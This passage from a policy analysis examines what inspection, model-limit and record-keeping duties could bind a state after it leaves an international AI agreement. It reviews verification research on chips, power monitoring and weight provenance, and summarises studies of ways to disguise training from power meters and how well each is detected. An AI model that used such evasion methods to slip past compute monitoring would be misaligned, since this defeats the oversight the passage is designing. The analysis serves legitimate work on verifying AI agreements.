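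The Convention's inspection period is also more flexible. Each plant's ten years start with its own certificate, whereas the INF Treaty's two 13-year inspection rights ended at every site at the same time in 2001. After the tenth year, the Convention's Executive Council decides what further checks a converted plant needs, so access can continue. Such a review would help if nobody could predict at signature how long a site would remain dangerous, but a state that had withdrawn would probably resist an open-ended duty that its former partners could renew.

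### Access that depended on membership

Each of these periods applied only while a state remained a party. If the United States had given notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 1 June 1996, Russian inspectors would have had to leave Utah that December, with more than four years of the 13-year inspection period left. Likewise, a state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention in the fourth year after converting a plant could close the plant to inspectors as soon as its 90 days' notice ended. The Convention's withdrawal article preserves a state's duties under other international law, such as the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, but not the inspections.

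The treaties are still useful to drafters, who can copy the agreed list of sites, the falling inspection quota and the separate time limit for each plant. They are much weaker evidence that a former party would admit inspectors. The INF inspections were reciprocal, with each side getting the same access to the other's sites. After withdrawal, the leaving state would admit inspectors without any right to send its own, unless the survival clause gave it one.

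When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its missile sites ended up in six new countries. Those countries took over its place in the treaty, so the inspections that followed were not a case of inspections continuing without a party. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine gained the right to inspect American sites as well as the duty to open their own.

Five other countries offer a closer precedent for a survival clause. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany had American missile sites on their territory but never joined the INF Treaty. In December 1987 they signed a separate agreement with the United States to allow Soviet inspections on their territory for the same 13 years. They had to approve flight plans within 90 minutes, issue visas and provide escorts at short notice. A state can therefore accept foreign inspectors for years without being a party to the treaty the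 inspectors enforce. However, these five countries wanted the treaty to succeed, and the sites belonged to an ally.

The American team at Votkinsk also stayed because a second treaty gave it a right of entry. An AI agreement could likewise put inspections in a separate treaty with a longer notice period for withdrawal. A state that left the main agreement would remain a full party to the inspection treaty, with a vote and a right to inspect others. It could still shut out the inspectors, as Russia did under New START, but it would be breaking a treaty it still belonged to.

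## Inspecting declared data centres after a state has left

INF inspectors looked for missiles several metres long, and they could tell within a day whether a closed base held any. State W's data centres would be harder to check. Its 100,000 chips are small, W is entitled to have them, and the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. After W's exit, verifiers would want to know whether the chips are still in the three buildings and what W is using them for.

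*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking a state's declared chip use and ruling out hidden use. It describes six ways of doing both: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little preparation. Until researchers make much more progress, a determined state could probably get around the technical methods.

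*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, according to a summary by the think tank IAPS. Those assumptions suit a state that has just withdrawn.

### Counting and sealing the chips

Scher and colleagues would require W to keep a register of the type, number and location of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Verifiers would need to check only a random sample of the 100,000 chips against this register. Suppose W had secretly replaced 1,600 chips with dummies. At the speed assumed for W's chips, the removed chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. A sample of about 190 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one dummy. Verifiers would have to sample about 3,000 chips to have the same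 chance of detecting the removal of only 100.

This works only if W cannot copy the identifying marks and cannot move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors could visit all three sites on the same day, or seal the rooms and film the doors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already relies on seals and cameras. Scher and colleagues cite more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities around the world.

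Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible in under two years. This would resemble the American monitoring of the gates at Votkinsk. They also propose cameras inside, probably installed by international inspectors and pointed at the chips, to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Neither measure exposes W's code or data, although a camera might record which staff work there and when.

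### Telling training from ordinary use

Verifiers could put a meter on the power supply of each data centre. During training, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, usually lacks this rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way of following the rhythm on simulated data. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator was not trying to hide. It raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute samples. A day contains 288 such samples, so verifiers who acted on every alarm would respond to about three false ones a day at each of W's sites. Combining a whole day's samples cuts the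 rate to roughly one false alarm in a thousand days.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that worked well was to vary drastically how much work the chips do in each step. At its most effective, it hid 73% of five-minute samples, but the combined test still caught 75% of the runs within six hours and 87% within a day. In a small real experiment, the method also made learning less efficient, so reaching the same result took 93% more computation. W's seven-hour run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take more than 13 hours, and the test would probably catch it.

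The figures are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm, and a test at a real site with many chips is planned but has not yet been done.

A probe on a single chip picks up more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most effective mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary use, and the software initially detected it only 48% to 88% of the time. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power at each update. Their method needs physical access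 to the chips and probably continuous monitoring on site.

Verifiers who look for known ways of disguising a workload can miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded the power pattern of an owner's declared work and used a monitor to flag anything else. On one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

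The recordings are the weak point, because verifiers have to make them on the owner's own chips and be sure that the owner is not secretly training at the time. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Each new kind of declared work also needs its own recording, so if W let verifiers read their old instruments but not make new recordings, W's normal work would soon set off alarms constantly.

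Power readings are a poor guide to how much computing a data centre does. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on its settings and on the numbers it is multiplying, which the owner controls and a power meter cannot detect. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed that the owner of an Nvidia A100 chip could hide work equal to at least 41% of its declared capacity. Under the tightest conditions, in which verifiers can also re-run the declared work, the verifiers still could not rule out hidden work of up to 5.9%. If that figure held for W's 100,000 chips, W could still complete a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days.

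The remaining technical methods require more from the owner. Verifiers need W's code, data and models to re-run declared work. They can use network taps to compare the traffic between chips with what W says it is running, but only if W leaves the traffic unencrypted or hands over the keys. Chips could also keep signed logs of their activity, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand attacks by the state that owns them.

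| Method | Maturity in late 2026 | People on site? | What W must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Usable now, though marks that W cannot copy would help | On every visit | Entry and an accurate register |
| Seals and cameras | Routine at nuclear sites | To install, check and repair them | A way to send out data |
| Power meter for a whole site | Tested in simulation | To install and check it | Access to the power supply |
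| Probe on each chip | Tested on single chips | Probably all the time | Access to the chips and supervised recordings |
| Network taps | Early designs, the strongest needing new hardware | To install and check them | Readable traffic |
| Re-running declared work | Researchers still working on how to detect faked results | Not necessarily | Code, data and models |
| Logs kept by the chips | Existing chips probably not secure enough | For random tampering checks | Approved software on its chips |
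| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now, with uncertain results | Regular contact with staff | Freedom for staff to talk |
| National intelligence | In use now | No | Nothing |

Counting, seals and cameras are the most mature of the methods that need W's permission, and they reveal the least about W's work, so a surviving duty should rely mainly on them. The site power meter is a reasonable addition because it needs no access to the computers, but drafters should not depend on it until someone has tested it at a real data centre.

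### The sites that W has not declared

Even a perfect inspection of W's declared data centres cannot show that W has no undeclared ones. While W is a party, other rules make a hidden site less likely. Under the 2025 draft, monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, the Coalition Technical Body approves every transfer, and the Executive Council can order up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

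These controls stop applying to W on 1 January 2031. It can then buy chips from anyone who will sell them, make its own, and install them anywhere. If it adds 100,000 chips a year at new sites, the declared chips will be half of its total at the end of 2031 and a quarter at the end of 2033. If the new chips are faster, the declared ones will provide an even smaller share of its computing power. Inspectors would therefore know less each year about what W can train, even if they found every seal intact for all three years.

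Evidence about undeclared sites also loses its legal force. A satellite photograph of a large undeclared data centre is evidence of a violation if the state that built it is a party. Once W has left, it is allowed to build one, so the same photograph no longer shows a violation. W could even move its AI researchers to the new site and leave the chips at the declared site running hospital software, which is all the inspectors would see.

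The remaining parties can partly fill this gap without W's help. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that an H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Scher also guessed that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. If the remaining parties control those factories, they can count what they sell to W or, as the draft presumes they would, refuse to sell at all. But they would miss smuggled chips and any that W made itself. Inspecting declared sites is therefore most useful in the first year or so, when W has had little time to build anything else.

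### The permissions that must survive too

A clause requiring only that "inspections shall continue" would fail, because W could still refuse inspectors entry. Inspectors need visas at short notice, the right to leave with their notes, and immunity from arrest for what they do on duty. Without immunity, W might charge an inspector with spying, which is a serious risk when the inspector comes from a rival state. The immunity has to outlast the survival period, or W could prosecute an inspector the day after that period ends.

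They also need to bring in seals, cameras and meters without customs delays, and to replace those that break. W will fear that a foreign device contains a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs, and that the host scan the devices, take a random few apart, and limit how much data they can send. W and the verifiers could do most of this while W is still a full party.

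Cameras and meters give quick warning only if their readings reach someone outside W. The clause should therefore reserve a data channel, specify what may pass through it, and treat an unexplained interruption as a refusal of access. A daily message confirming that the seals are intact would reveal very little, while raw power readings would reveal more, including how busy each site is.

W will not want to pay for inspections of itself once it has left, and the remaining parties may lose interest after a change of government. Every party could therefore pay into a fund while it is a member, and the fund would cover inspections of any state that leaves for the full survival period. With only three sites and a few dozen visits, the cost would be small compared with W's $3 billion of chips.

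Last, the Technical Body would need explicit authority to take reports from a state that is no longer a party. The draft also requires it to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which W could hardly accept if one of them was the reason it left. A small panel from neutral states could instead hold the raw data and tell the remaining parties only whether the chips are present, whether the seals are intact and whether W has refused anything. The clause could also copy a protection from the draft, which requires both the inspected and the requesting state to approve the members of a challenge inspection team.

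### A sample inspection clause

A clause built on these points might read as follows:

1. Within 30 days of giving notice, the leaving state lists every AI chip at its declared data centres. Verifiers check the list and seal the sites while the state is still a party.
2. For three years after withdrawal takes effect, the state gives 14 days' notice before it moves, sells or destroys any listed chip, and lets verifiers watch.
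3. Verifiers may make 12 short-notice visits in the first year, eight in the second and four in the third, at declared sites of their choice.
4. Seals, cameras and one power meter per site stay in place. The state does not interfere with them and lets verifiers repair them.
5. The rules on visas, immunity, equipment, data, confidentiality and funding continue for the same three years, and immunity continues afterwards for acts during that time.
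6. If the state blocks a visit or a data channel for more than 48 hours, the neutral panel informs all the remaining parties within a day.
7. The duty lapses if the remaining parties leak inspection data or attack a declared site that is in compliance.

W's list of chips would therefore be checked by early 2030, and inspectors could make up to 24 visits between 1 January 2031 and 1 January 2034. The quota of visits falls over time, as it did under the INF Treaty, but here because the listed chips will make up a shrinking share of those W owns.

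If verifiers chose sites and dates at random, each data centre would receive about four visits in 2031. After W secretly removed something from a site, the next visit there would come three months later on average, or nine months later in 2033. Visits are therefore much too rare to rely on alone. The cameras and seals have to detect removals, and the visits check that the cameras and seals are genuine.

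### A narrow duty or a broad one

The sample clause lets W use its listed chips however it wants, as long as it does not move them without notice. W could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the first week of 2031 and still comply. The power meters would probably show that W was training something, but not what, and W would not have to explain.

A broad clause would also keep the limits on use. W could run its existing models and do non-AI work, but it could not carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP at the declared sites. Verifiers would need most of the methods in the table, including probes, supervised recordings and access to W's code. They would also need a procedure for following up alarms. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a breach. W would have to spend years answering questions about its computing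 from a body it had chosen to leave.

The broad duty would be easier to check if W also had to keep its chips in small groups joined by slow cables, because inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. Better methods for training across slow connections would weaken this restriction, and W could replace the cables once it had expelled the inspectors.

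The broad duty would be more valuable if W obeyed it, but it forbids the activity W most likely withdrew to pursue. It also covers only the old sites, so W could legally avoid it by buying new chips. The narrow duty is more likely to survive because it places little burden on W and relies on methods that already work. It would make it hard for W to disperse 100,000 chips to hidden sites, though it would not stop W from training.

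### If W refuses the inspectors

Even the narrow duty may be more than W will accept. A state that leaves because it feels threatened will not want people chosen by its rivals inside buildings that may now serve its army. Russia refused to admit American inspectors under New START while it was still a party. Inspectors also learn a site's layout, which would help anyone who later wanted to bomb it, and the 2025 draft reserves the right to strike.

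Better technology could weaken this objection. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. But most of those tools are still at the research stage, and a government in a crisis may distrust any foreign device on its premises.

Supporters can reply that the clause is useful even when W breaks it, because a refusal to admit inspectors is a warning. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that others may presume it indicates a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without a survival clause, W could lawfully turn inspectors away on 1 January 2031, and the remaining parties could infer little from the refusal.

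How much they can infer from a refusal depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that W is preparing a large training run, and that W would refuse inspectors nine times out of ten if it were. If an innocent W would refuse half the time to protect military secrets, a refusal raises their estimate to only about 44%. If an innocent W would refuse just one time in ten, it raises the estimate to about 79%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate another reason to prefer the narrow duty. An innocent state has less reason to refuse an inspection that would do it little harm, so a refusal is stronger evidence that the state is preparing a run.

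How much warning the remaining parties get depends on what W does next. If W has prepared in secret and shuts out the inspectors on the day it starts training, it can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP well before the 48 hours in the sample clause are up. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would finish within three days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a month. Only the largest run would leave the remaining parties time to meet, agree on sanctions and put them into effect.

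They would have longer if W cut the cameras in order to move its chips, because it would have to disconnect, transport and reinstall them. If W started building a new site only after its exit, the warning could last about four months, the fastest construction time in Finke's account. If it already had an empty building with power and cooling, the move might take only weeks.

A refusal would therefore give hours or days of warning of a training run at the declared sites, and weeks or months of warning that W was hiding its chips. W's notice of withdrawal has already given the remaining parties a year to prepare for either. The refusal is their signal to act, but it will help only if they have decided in advance what to do, such as stopping all chip sales to W on the day the panel reports.

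## Keeping limits on models trained during membership

Seals and cameras can show that State W's chips are still in their buildings, but W could copy its covered model elsewhere over a network. By a common rule of thumb for matching a model's size to its training data, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model with roughly 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive or in the memory of two H100 chips. W has 100,000 chips, so inspectors could not determine whether it was running the model even if they counted the chips every day.

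If W erases its model in front of inspectors, any other copy still works, whereas destroying a missile or a chemical plant leaves one fewer. W can also alter the model until it no longer resembles the original. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the usual methods: training the model further, quantising it (storing the weights less precisely), pruning it (removing parts) and merging its weights with those of another model. W can also train a new model on the old one's answers, which is called distillation, without copying any weights.

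### The limits that could survive

| Limit | What it protects against | What would count as a breach by W |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of the weights | Anyone in the world getting a model that nobody can recall | The weights, or those of an altered version, are open to public download |
| No transfer abroad | Another state getting the model without accepting any limits | W or one of its companies gives a foreign body a copy |
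| Continued security standards | Theft by spies, criminals or staff | W drops an agreed safeguard, such as encrypted storage |
| No further training above a threshold | A permitted model becoming a much stronger one | Further training of the model exceeds the threshold in total |
| Notice of new uses | Surprise, for example when the model starts doing military work | W starts a listed use without announcing it |
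| Deletion | Any use at all | W keeps a copy |
| Deposit with a third party | Verifiers having nothing to compare later models with | W hands over a fake or incomplete copy |

States drafting a ban on transfer have to specify whether it covers remote use. W might let foreign customers query the model over the internet without giving them the weights, and those customers could train their own model on its answers. But W would probably refuse a ban on all foreign use, because it would end an ordinary business.

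The limit on further training could use the figure from Scher and colleagues' draft, which caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP. They intended the cap for older models whose weights were already public, since governments couldn't stop people from using those models but could still prevent large modifications. For W, the cap is a fifth of the compute it used to train the covered model. W could reach it in about 42 minutes with all its chips, or in just under two days with 1,600 of them. The cap has to apply to the total of all later runs, or W could stop just short of it and start again.

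A duty to announce new uses needs a list of the uses it covers, because almost any change could be called new. The list might include choosing military targets and doing AI research.

### Tests that compare weights

Most of these limits have to cover altered versions of a model, or the withdrawing state could escape them by making a small change. Verifiers must therefore be able to tell whether a later model descends from the covered one. The most reliable tests use the weights of both models.

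Tests can show whether one model was derived from another because training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small processing units in an arbitrary order. Shuffling the units and rearranging their connections to match leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Two developers who start from different random numbers will end up with their units in unrelated orders, even if they train on the same data. Further training usually changes what each unit does only slightly, and leaves it in its place.

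Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the paired units are in the same positions. In unrelated models the positions agree only by chance, so the researchers can calculate exactly how likely a given level of agreement is. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models of the same design, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 37.5% as many as were used to train its ancestor, Meta's Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from a larger version of Llama 2.

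The random start leaves a lasting trace even when the later training data are very different. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), researchers trained a model further on either children's stories or computer code and could still distinguish the results from models with the same later training but a different start.

W could defeat the simplest test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that shuffling does not affect. It pairs up the units in two different ways and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works on models of different sizes, and it still recognised a model after the researchers had replaced one of its layers with a newly trained one. The test has no guaranteed error rate, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models it gave false matches about as often as chance would predict.

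Other tests are much less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six tests on seven families of models, in most cases using 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Two tests based on weights missed 6% and 8% of the related pairs and raised no false alarms. Three others compared how the models represent the same text internally. At the cut-off the researchers used, these caught every related pair but flagged between 71% and 100% of the unrelated ones, probably because models that learn from similar text come to represent it in similar ways. The researchers' own test, which measures how strongly each layer changes the representation as text passes through the model, made no errors.

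A treaty body should treat that perfect score with caution. The 672 unrelated pairs all come from the same seven families, so they are not 672 independent trials. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), a study of hidden marks that pass from one model to another, found no false alarms in ten unmarked models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 26%.

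Pruning and merging can also weaken the evidence. When Tang and colleagues tested pruned versions of Llama 2, the simplest weight comparison showed almost no resemblance to the original. *FPEdit* (2025) describes a mark that a developer places in a model's weights. When the marked model was merged with another, the mark almost always survived if the other model made up 20% of the result, but only 58% of the time if it made up 30%.

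Further training seems to be less effective at hiding a model's origin. In tests of *SELF* (2025), another method based on weights, researchers trained Llama 2 until its performance had badly declined, and its fingerprint was still close to the original. But W could go much further than any of the model builders in the study by Zhu and colleagues. In under three days, its chips could give the covered model 20 times its original training, so about 95% of the computation behind the result would date from after W's exit. The tests might no longer work, and W could reasonably argue that it had made a new model.

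W may also use the covered model's code and data to train a larger model from a fresh random start. This "sibling" contains none of the covered model's weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier weight tests had trouble distinguishing siblings from unrelated models. Their own measure, based on the overall size of the weights in each layer, separated unrelated models, siblings and true descendants more clearly. A surviving limit should cover only true descendants, because a rule that included siblings would in effect restrict W's know-how.

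### Tests that compare answers

If W keeps the model's weights secret, outsiders can test the model only by questioning it, and only if W offers it to the public. The method in *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from a sequence of whole numbers that the model produces on request. It identified the correct model out of 51 in 701 of 756 attempts (93%). But it misidentified the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as its successor, GLM-5.3, in 58% of single answers, and half the time when given five answers. The tests in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) also often failed to distinguish close relatives. Their accuracy for pairs of related Llama models was mostly between 55% and 70%, when guessing would give 50%.

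An altered version of W's model would not be on anyone's list of candidates, so verifiers would do better to test whether a suspect model's outputs match the covered model's more often than an unrelated model's would. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the next words that two models predict after random prompts, and uses other models as controls. Verifiers would need to be able to run the covered model to use it. Even then, a separate model that W had trained on the same data might match the covered model almost as closely as an altered version would.

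*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by using the order of the original model's training data. A sibling trained on the same data in a different order should not be mistaken for a descendant. The test gives exact probabilities, but it is expensive to run and works only if someone has kept a record of the order.

### When a new model learns from the old one's answers

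Distillation defeats the weight tests. The new model has its own random start, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent by definition.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a model and an earlier version of it predict the answers of each possible teacher. If the later version has improved much more for one teacher than for the others, its developers probably trained it on that teacher's answers. The researchers distilled 19 small models from three teachers and detected 13 of them. They detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which does not.

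The researchers then removed the true teacher from the list of candidates to see whether the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the detection threshold using other students of the same teacher. Without such students, it identified the wrong teacher in five of 19 cases. Verifiers would be in this second situation with W's covered model, unless they had a copy and could train students on its answers to set the threshold.

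The test also needs an earlier version of the suspect model, the probability the suspect assigns to each word, and the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they could no longer identify it as the teacher of any of its students. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports perfect accuracy from text alone, but DeepSeek-R1 was the only suspected teacher, and the researchers had to train stand-ins for both teacher and student.

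Another approach is to hide a statistical mark in a teacher model's answers, so that student models trained on them pick it up. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes one such method. Tests in *Watermark Basins* (2026) suggest that verifiers could choose the rate of false accusations in advance, since thresholds set for a given rate came close to producing it. These marks can help a company catch someone who copies its model, but they would not help against W, which owns the covered model and could turn the marking off before collecting answers for training.

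A ban on distillation would also be hard to word. In one experiment by Rawat and colleagues, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher. If the public has used W's covered model for two years, its answers will be widespread online, and later models may learn from some of them by accident. The clause should therefore define a descendant by its weights and leave distillation out. W could then legally pass on much of the old model's ability, but a ban that nobody could check would not have prevented that.

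### What verifiers could check in State W

Publishing a model's weights is the only breach that would be obvious to outsiders. If the weights appear on a download site in March 2031, anyone can get them, and verifiers can run the strongest tests because they have the whole model.

They still need something to compare it with, and W should provide this in 2030, while it is still a party. The obvious choice is a full copy of the weights. The draft by Scher and colleagues already lets the Coalition Technical Body ask for one, and bars other parties from using it without the owner's consent. As with inspection data, W might insist on a neutral holder, such as a vault in a third country. W could then blame the vault if the weights leaked.

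A fingerprint would avoid this problem. The one Tang and colleagues designed takes up less than a third of a megabyte, and nobody could run the model from it. Verifiers would run 200 secret test inputs through the covered model and record how its layers respond. They could later run the same inputs through any published model they suspected. They should make the fingerprint at W's data centre, from the model W is using, so that W cannot substitute another. Tests that compare answers would need more than a fingerprint, but they are too weak to base a duty on.

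Outsiders might discover some other breaches by luck. If W announces a new public product, they can see that W has a new use for the model. If W gives the weights to a company in a state that is still a party, inspectors there may find them. But if W sends the weights on a drive to a friendly government outside the agreement, probably only an informant or a spy would reveal the transfer.

Two of the limits can be checked only with access to W's sites or records. Auditors could visit the places where W stores the weights, see who can reach them and stage a test break-in without looking at the weights, but they could not be sure that W had no copies elsewhere. To enforce the cap on further training, verifiers would need W's code and compute logs, which the narrow inspection duty does not give them. Even if they had these, W could still train the models at an undeclared site.

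No check can confirm that W has deleted a model or is not using it secretly. Inspectors can watch W erase a file, but they cannot search every drive in the country for copies. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to verify whether an existing AI is doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence, than whether someone is creating a new one. They wrote this about states that were still parties and had inspectors in their data centres.

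### The burden on supervised work

W can fairly object that these limits restrict the wrong models. In 2031 it could publish a model that had used 20 times as much computation and that no outsider had examined, but not the covered model, whose training code inspectors had read and approved. A company in W that had worked under supervision would face restrictions that a competitor starting a year later would avoid. W might even replace the supervised model with an unsupervised one, or delay training until after it had left the agreement.

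The usual reply is that W built the covered model while its rivals held back and let it buy chips. W's approval to build it was also conditional. Under Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, some AI systems may be acceptable only under international supervision, and only parties may have them. A state that leaves with its model keeps the benefit without meeting these conditions.

The strength of this argument depends on which state is leaving. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A common limit on training holds back the leader and gives the others time to catch up, so a state that started behind may leave in a better position than an open race would have given it. But Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement, so if the United States withdrew, it could say that its covered model was weaker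 than the one it would otherwise have built.

The reply also supports some limits better than others. Because W's rivals restrained themselves, they have a claim that W should not spread the model to people who accepted no limits. Their restraint is a much weaker reason to stop a hospital in W from improving a model it already uses.

Drafters could remove most of the unfairness by broadening the ban on publication. W would promise not to publish any model trained with more than 10²² FLOP until the survival period ended, whether it had trained the model before or after leaving. Supervised work would then face no extra restrictions, and verifiers would not have to prove that one model descended from another, although they would have to estimate how much computation had gone into a published model. W may resist a limit on work it did after its exit, but the limit would require no inspectors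 and would leave W free to train and use whatever models it liked.

### The limits worth writing down

The ban on publishing models should come first. Verifiers can detect and prove a breach, and a state that wants its models for its own army or industry gives up little by keeping them private. The ban is useful only while the model is better than those already public, so it should lapse once an equally capable one is publicly available. This could happen early, since by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these had public weights.

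Once people have downloaded a model's weights, W cannot recall them and later sanctions cannot undo the breach, so the clause has to work by deterrence. The remaining parties should fix the penalty in advance and tie it to something W will still need, such as chips or spare parts. Before it leaves, W should also pass a law forbidding its companies and their staff to publish the weights, because a company may want to release a model even if the government does not.

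W may say, perhaps truthfully, that a thief published the weights. Tests on Miqu established which model it came from, but such tests cannot identify who leaked it. W should therefore be responsible for a leak if it had let the agreed safeguards lapse, which is the main reason to keep the security standards in force. Auditors could check compliance during the visits that the inspection clause already allows. W should also have to report a theft within 48 hours so that other states can prepare before the model spreads.

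The agreement should ban transferring the weights as well as publishing them. Otherwise, the withdrawing state could give them to a foreign company that would publish them. The transfer ban will be hard to enforce against the withdrawing state alone, so the remaining parties should also promise not to accept the weights. Inspectors can check compliance with that promise on the remaining parties' territory.

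The cap on further training is worth including only if W also accepts the broad inspection duty, since otherwise nobody could tell whether W was obeying it. A duty to give notice of new uses would also be hard to verify without inspections, and could be left to voluntary announcements. A duty to delete the model would be worse than no duty, because W could erase one copy on camera and keep another, and the remaining parties might plan as if the model were gone.

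## Keeping training records and compute logs

A duty to keep files is easier to check than a duty to delete them, because verifiers can ask State W to produce a file. After W leaves, training records and compute logs would help the remaining parties find out whether it secretly broke the limits in 2029 and what it has learned to build. They would also help trace a published model to the earlier model it came from, and help inspectors establish a starting point if W later rejoins.

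An agreement could impose three separate duties on W: to keep its files unaltered, to deposit copies or digital fingerprints of them with another body, and to let verifiers read them. Keeping the files requires only storage. Letting verifiers read them exposes W's methods, and after 2031 W would have to cooperate each time. A deposit is the easiest to secure, because W can make it while still a party, and the remaining parties could probably keep it afterwards.

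### What to keep, and how much space it needs

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Rough size for W |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips did W have, and where? | 10 megabytes |
| Run descriptions, with code and settings | What did W say it was training, and with how much computation? | Under 1 gigabyte |
| Saved versions of the model | Did the described training really produce this model? | 250 terabytes or more |
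| Training data, in the order of use | What did the model learn from? | 5 terabytes |
| Fingerprints of the data | Has W changed the data since? | 10 megabytes |
| Compute logs | Which chips were busy, and when? | 1 terabyte a year |
| Power logs | Did a site do work that the compute logs leave out? | Under 1 gigabyte a year |
| Network logs | Were chips working together on one large run? | Depends on the detail |

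W writes most of these records itself, so each is weak evidence on its own, and verifiers learn more by comparing them. Suppose the compute logs show all 100,000 chips busy for a week in 2029. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips could have done about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that week. If W's run descriptions for the same week add up to only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, W has to explain the other 98%. W could falsify the logs too, so readings from the verifiers' own power meters are a useful but rough check.

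The saved versions take up nearly all the space. To restart training from one of them, W needs the weights, the running averages that determine the next adjustment, the state of the random number generator and the current position in the data. At about 14 bytes per weight, a complete saved version of W's 65-billion-weight model takes up 0.9 terabytes, seven times as much as the finished weights.

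The rule of thumb that gave the model's size also implies that W trained the model on about 1.3 trillion tokens. If each training step used 4.7 million tokens, the run had about 270,000 steps. Saving a version every 1,000 steps would take 250 terabytes, which would cost about $12,500 if storage is $50 a terabyte. Saving one every 100 steps would take 2,500 terabytes and cost about $125,000. W has $3 billion of chips, so it could not plausibly object to either cost.

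### What a deposited hash can show

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to the file, or to construct a second file with the same hash.

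In 2029, W could calculate the hash of each saved version and send it to a registry in a neutral state, which would record the date. The registry would not see the files' contents. If W shows a panel one of these files in 2032, the panel can calculate the hash again, and a match means nobody has altered the file since 2029.

A hash alone does not keep a short record secret. If W lodged the hash of a chip count, anyone could find the count by hashing every number up to a million until one matched. W can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keeping that number with the file. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses this method for the record of every training step.

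W can also combine its hashes in pairs, then combine the results the same way until only one hash is left. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a 2020 paper, describes how such a hash tree lets a developer disclose a small part of its training data for checking and keep the rest private. If W divided its run into 2,700 segments, it could lodge a single hash for the whole run. To prove later that a segment belonged to the run, W would reveal that segment and 12 hashes from the tree, which take up less than 400 bytes.

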